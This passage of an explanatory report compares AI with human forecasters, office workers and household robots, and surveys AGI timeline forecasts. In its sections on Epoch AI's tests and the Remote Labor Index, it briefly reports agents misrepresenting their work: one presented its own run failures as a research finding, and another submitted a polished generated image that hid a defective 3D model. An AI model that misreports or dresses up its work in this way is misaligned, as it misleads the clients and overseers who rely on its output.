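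Superforecasters didn't demonstrably beat the price either, although they and Cassi's system came closest. If an AI system matches superforecasters on these questions, both may be about as good as the crowd, so the match is weak evidence about independent judgement.

An AI system can also look up market prices itself. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on websites that track market forecasts. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while market prices implied a little over 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but a 92% forecast would have had a Brier penalty of only 0.0064, so it would take many such cases to show that the superforecasters had a real advantage.

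Some AI forecasts contain information that prediction market prices lack. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes the AIA Forecaster, built by the investment firm Bridgewater. The system was less accurate than busy prediction markets, but combining its forecast with the market price gave better results than the price alone.

### Leaked answers and easy questions

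Testing an AI system on past events risks leaking the answers. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or its search engine may return a page edited after the event. The *Financial Times* test used past decisions, so it had to control for this. Metaculus and ForecastBench avoid the problem by using questions about events that haven't happened yet.

The choice of questions also affects which side does better. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that dataset questions may favour AI because they involve looking up a lot of data. Good Judgment argues that some market questions are similar, and gives the example of whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A climate database helps a lot in answering that, but it wouldn't help much in estimating the chance of a coup.

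The Metaculus questions in spring 2026 covered topics from elections to cryptocurrencies, and all resolved within about five months. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Only some of the questions concerned geopolitics, so even a clear win for the bots wouldn't directly refute Narayanan and Kapoor.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a closer match to their prediction. It collects forecasts of political events from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists other kinds of question that still need testing, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. These are harder to score because only one of the possible election results happens.

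### Start-ups and company earnings

AI has done much better than people at some business forecasts, though against weaker competition. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) asked which of 30 technology projects then raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, would raise the most. Each AI model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. The researchers turned these into a ranking and waited for the fundraising to close.

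They also asked 346 managers recruited online and three investors with business degrees, all of whom had the same information as the models. Measured by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship, people scored between 0.04 and 0.45, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. It put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 60% for the best person.

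With only 30 projects, the model's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The managers also weren't professional forecasters, and three investors are too few to represent their profession. The model outperformed experienced business people, but we can't tell from this result how a superforecasting team would have done.

*I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) describes a journalist's trial of an AI system from the company Samaya. The system forecast company earnings more accurately than analysts 40 times out of 50. Luck would almost never produce that record if the two were equally good. But companies usually report earnings somewhat above analysts' estimates, so a rule that raised every estimate slightly might also beat the analysts more often than not.

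### How the bots work

Most successful bots are built around general-purpose language models. Cassi's system and the leading Metaculus bots follow roughly the same steps:

1. A language model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
2. The software collects news and data, then discards anything old or irrelevant.
3. One or more models read the rest and estimate a probability, often several times.
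4. The software combines the estimates, for example by taking the median. Some systems use another model to resolve disagreements between them.

The AIA Forecaster also makes a statistical correction at the end, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. Metaculus instructs its own bots to consider how much time is left and what will happen if nothing changes, then to describe one way the answer could be yes and one way it could be no. It also reminds them that the world usually changes slowly.

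Averaging repeated estimates improves forecasts by reducing noise. Suppose a model's estimates for the same question vary with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. This adds 0.12² = 0.0144 to its expected Brier score. Averaging nine independent estimates cuts that to 0.0016. But if the model's estimates are on average 15 points too high, that bias adds 0.15² = 0.0225 no matter how many estimates are averaged.

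In spring 2026 the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, so averaging across bots improved the score by two or three points. The 19-point improvement since spring 2025 can't have come from averaging, because Metaculus was already averaging ten bots then. Adding weak bots made the average worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

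The evidence on reading is mixed. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compared 11 bots that used the same model with different search setups and found no clear difference between them. All of them could search, so the comparison doesn't show how much search itself helps. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that once everyone uses a leading model, the software around it makes a much larger difference, but that software does both the searching and the averaging.

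The Kickstarter results give the clearest sign of better judgement by the model. Everyone saw the same project descriptions, so the model couldn't win by finding more news. Greater consistency doesn't explain its lead either, because averaging the managers' answers should have removed much of their individual noise, yet no crowd beat the best model. The model must have made better use of the descriptions, perhaps because it had already read about far more products and customers in training than any manager has encountered.

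### Ceiling or crossing point

AI can already forecast more questions than humans can in the same time. The co-director of a forecasting programme at the research organisation RAND said that human forecasters would need months to make even a first forecast on all the questions the programme tracks. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks.

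The tie on accuracy fits both predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI not to get meaningfully ahead of trained teams, and so far it hasn't. But a system that was going to overtake people would also have to draw level first, and the bots closed a 20-point gap in about a year. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) abandoned an earlier view that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, partly because they can now solve open problems in mathematics. De Neufville works with Preseen, whose bot came third in the spring Cup.

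The details of the spring 2026 result are evidence against a shared limit. If both teams had made the best possible use of the available evidence, they would have given the same probabilities. But the confidence interval implies that their scores differed by about 18 points on a typical question, as they would if one team said 70% and the other 58%. At least one team therefore could have used the evidence better. This proves only a small room for improvement, because averaging 70% and 58% improves on the two forecasts' average Brier score by just 0.0036 (0.06²).

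More seasons against fresh human teams would help separate the two explanations. If newer models stopped gaining on the professionals, and combining the two teams' forecasts no longer improved on either, both would probably be near a shared limit. If the bots took a lead that kept growing, that would show that people had been well short of that limit. Scores vary so much between questions that distinguishing a two-point lead from a tie would take more than 300 questions, about three times as many as the teams shared in spring.

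Narayanan and Kapoor would also let the human forecasters use AI. A bot would then have to beat a team that could see its forecast, as Google's model did with hurricane tracks. The bot can win only if the team's changes make the forecast worse.

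## Whole jobs: office work and household robots

Most paid work, unlike a forecasting question, has no settled wording and no set date on which someone will mark the answer. An employee told to "sort out the Leeds contract" has to find out what is wrong with it, learn how the firm handled the last one, decide when the new draft is good enough to send, and answer for any mistakes found later.

A whole job tests general superiority more directly than a single task does. A worker who drafts well but doesn't notice that the client has changed its name will send out a contract with the wrong name on it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* points out that most benchmarks have covered fairly narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs and solving mathematics problems. People who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

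### Ten steps at 95%

Suppose a job has ten steps and a worker gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting the whole job right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To reach 95% for the whole job, the worker would have to get each step right 99.5% of the time.

People usually correct themselves as they work. If the worker notices and repairs half of the errors, each step is right 97.5% of the time and the whole job 78% of the time. A worker who repairs nine errors in ten finishes 95% of jobs correctly. Two workers who make the same number of errors can therefore differ greatly in how often an employer can use the result, depending on how well they check their work.

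### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether AI could replace its own staff. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes how Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand over some regular tasks to AI agents in February 2026. The agents failed all of them, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the larger test that followed in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

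Epoch AI graded the work with a rubric, a list of requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet. A score of 100% means the organisation would be happy to automate the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the joint highest average score, 65%. In November Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and Hong reports that none met the employee standard.

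A score of 65% was a failure on every task, because Hong and colleagues would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. The requirements that models missed were also often the harder ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments.

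A small error can ruin a project. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what those models could do, whereas a careful researcher would have noticed the missing answers and raised the limit. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a graph too cluttered to read easily.

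The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Kinniment and colleagues found a similar weakness on tasks that need judgement, so the pattern probably doesn't just reflect one employer's preferences.

The test somewhat understates how much of Epoch AI's work AI can do, because the researchers removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task. If the task had stayed in with a perfect score and every task counted equally, the average would have risen only from 65% to about 68%, but the number of tasks ready for automation would have risen from none to one.

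The human baseline is also high because it describes finished work from employees, who can normally ask a colleague what a request means and revise a draft after criticism. First drafts from new employees who couldn't ask anything would probably score below 100% too. To measure the gap between people and AI, Epoch AI would need to grade such drafts with the same rubric. An employee would also remember the criticism on later tasks, whereas a model would need notes or further training.

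### A research project and a simulated working day

Epoch AI has also tested whether agents can do one part of AI research from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its attempt to have them invent a new machine-learning technique. The goal was to match the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention, unseen by the agents, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments, but their best technique achieved only 15% of that improvement.

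This human baseline is a single published success. Researchers seldom publish ideas that don't work, so a typical research team with the same budget might also have achieved much less than the chosen paper reports. The result shows that agents could not match this one good human invention on demand, but it doesn't show how they compare with the average researcher.

AI does better in a simulated office. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in nine-hour working days, in which duties changed and the models had to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%. If failures were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete every day of a five-day week about one week in six.

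The best model did much better than most of the others, which suggests that performance on this sort of work is changing quickly, so an average across models would be a poor guide to what AI can do.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two broader tests compare AI with professionals on paid work, and their results are very different. One is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and its tasks require products such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide presentation. Experts in each occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 model matched or beat the professional in 70.9% of comparisons.

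The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and product design. The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the work of a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

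GPT-5.2 managed 2.5% on this index. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results, from July 2026:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5 was tested on 240 projects, so sampling error alone means its true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 21%. The three newest models also had better tools than the earlier ones, including a second agent that criticised each result until the first agent fixed it, so some of the improvement came from the software around the models.

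GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on one test and 2.5% on the other mainly because the tests contain different work. A language model can write a brief or fill in a spreadsheet largely by producing text and code. Many freelance projects require it to operate professional software, look at the result and adjust it. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were still crude.

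AI agents are getting better at using software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best agent on the original OSWorld came within six percentage points of people. The human score on the original test doesn't apply to OSWorld 2.0, so it can't show whether Astra has caught up with people.

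The index also gives credit only for complete projects. If a project has ten independent requirements, an agent that meets each one 69% of the time completes 2.5% of projects. At 83% it completes 15.8%, and at 93% it would complete almost half. Real requirements aren't independent, but the calculation shows why scores on a test like this can stay close to zero for years and then rise quickly. For the same reason, a 65% rubric score at Epoch AI and a low automation rate may reflect quite similar ability.

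Submitted work also needs careful inspection. One project asked for a floor plan, a 3D model and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Someone who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

The Center for AI Safety found that an automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25%. To spot problems in the work, the judge had to open the files in professional software, which AI agents do badly. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval has a milder shortfall, agreeing with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with each other.

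Neither test fully represents a job. GDPval supplies a complete request and the necessary files, so the model doesn't have to find out what the client wants. The index also begins with a written brief. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing work according to each sector's share of the economy. Their test concentrates on fields where they expect the best models to be most useful, such as chip design and law, and leaves out government and real estate. That is sensible for someone deciding where to spend money on AI, but a claim of general superiority also has to cover the sectors left out.

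On the Remote Labor Index, projects that take people longer were not harder for AI, so the time horizons that METR measures on software don't apply to freelance work in general. Models finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. They couldn't reliably transcribe music or test a real-time game, even when a skilled person could do so quickly.

AI is not yet clearly cheaper than freelancers on these projects either. The researchers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, because more than five in six attempts failed, while the average freelancer's price was $600. The true figure is lower because many attempts cost less than the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to check which results were acceptable.

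### Robots in the home

No robot can do a cleaner's or a carer's job in an ordinary house. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks. The success rate has reached 89.4% on RLBench, which tests simulated robot arms on short tasks such as opening a drawer.

Part of that gap comes from the setting. A simulator can put the drawer handle within the arm's reach, give every object a known shape and restart after a failure. In a real kitchen, the handle may be greasy, a tea towel may hide the cup, and a robot that drops a glass has to deal with the broken pieces. The robot's hand also hides what it is holding, so the robot has to judge by touch whether a plate is slipping.

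Household robots' demonstrations look much better than their success rates. In January 2026 the American company Figure showed a humanoid robot walking around a kitchen to empty and refill a dishwasher. The robot took about four minutes, and no person controlled it. The task is hard because a robot leaning over to reach a low rack has to keep its balance while its hands are full.

A video can prove that a robot can do a task, but not how often it succeeds. A robot with a 12% success rate has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a company could film repeated attempts and make an excellent video of a robot too unreliable for household use. Buyers need to know how often the robot succeeds in kitchens its developers have never visited, and how much damage it does when it fails.

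### Moravec's paradox

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. It has held up rather well, since AI systems now prove theorems that defeated specialists but still fail at most housework.

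Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did so badly left fewer descendants. Abstract reasoning is far more recent, so evolution has had little time to improve it, and people find it hard. They find walking easy because they are unaware of how much work the brain does to keep them upright. How hard a task feels is therefore a bad guide to how much computation it needs.

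Driving complicates this explanation, because it relies heavily on perception and movement, yet Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do. However, a car has only a few controls, chiefly for steering and speed, and the main aim in driving is to avoid touching anything. A household robot has to coordinate dozens of joints and touch things constantly. Towels, electric cables and half-full bin bags change shape as the robot handles them, which makes the result of each movement hard to predict.

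AI became good at recognising images and speech, even though these abilities are also old in evolutionary terms. In both cases, developers had huge collections of recorded examples. This suggests that AI lags in household work as much because data is missing as because physical skill is inherently difficult.

### The shortage of physical data

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person roughly 750 million hours to read at 250 words a minute. In the same year, the company Physical Intelligence trained its robot model π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, a large collection for the field. The 75,000-fold difference is hard to dismiss, even though an hour of reading and an hour of movement don't contain the same amount of useful information.

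Robot data is slow to collect because it must be recorded in real time. Developers often have a person control the robot's arms remotely while the robot records camera footage and its joint movements. Working day and night, 10,000 robots would need more than eight years to record 750 million hours. Data from one robot may also be of limited use for another with different hands.

The cheaper substitutes all have drawbacks. Online videos show millions of people cooking and cleaning, but not how hard they grip or push. Simulators can provide unlimited practice and record every force, but they model cloth, liquids and friction imperfectly, so a skill learned in simulation may fail in a real sink. Robots already at work can collect data as they go, much as robotaxis do, but household robots may need data from many homes before they work well, and few households will buy one before then.

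### Forecasts of different milestones

Forecasts of when AI will become generally superior can seem to disagree more than they do because people have different milestones in mind. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. Mollick considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this definition, with important gaps. The definition deliberately excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, so this assessment is compatible with the failures at Epoch AI and in kitchens.

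Three forecasters used other definitions in November 2026:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% chance before 2029 |
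| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, assumes in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Previously, even the forecaster who expected automated AI researchers soonest gave only even odds that they would arrive before 2029. The main evidence for revising the forecasts is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If this speedup continues, better AI would produce still better AI, and progress in other fields would follow quickly.

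Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a much lower bar with "minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do but doesn't have to beat experts. He gives it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, though Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) calls the estimate provisional. He has expected AGI at around this date for more than a decade, originally because computing power and data were growing exponentially. That argument doesn't depend on AI speeding up its own development.

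Erdil, a researcher who has long been sceptical of rapid automation, gave both forecasts in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The 2040 median means that Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come before that year as after it. Erdil set out the reasoning in a 2025 essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. It rests partly on Moravec's paradox, which implies that AI's success at reasoning is a poor guide to when it will master abilities that people take for granted. Erdil also argued that AI research needs computing power for experiments, so adding automated researchers would not speed it up in proportion.

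Legg and Erdil could both be right, because a system might do the mental work of a typical person in 2027 while robots that can do plumbing and nursing take until 2040. But Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree about the next few years. Erdil gives a broadly similar milestone a lower probability than the project does, even when allowing an extra year.

The Remote Labor Index gives some support to the shorter timelines, at least for digital work. The best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months, so the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grew about sevenfold. If the odds kept growing at that rate, AI would complete about 58% of the projects by early 2027 and 91% by late 2027. This extrapolation is fragile because it relies on a few models, and better tools produced some of the increase. Even so, the rapid growth makes the 15.8% rate weaker evidence of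 a long wait than it would be on its own.

The strongest evidence against AI taking over research very quickly is the experiment by Owen and Bye, in which agents reached only 15% of the gain from one human invention. AI can speed up a laboratory considerably even if it can't produce such inventions, because researchers also spend much of their time on code and data. The AI Futures Project can be right about 2027 only if agents very soon start choosing and carrying out good projects by themselves. Household robots would still need practice in real kitchens if that happened.
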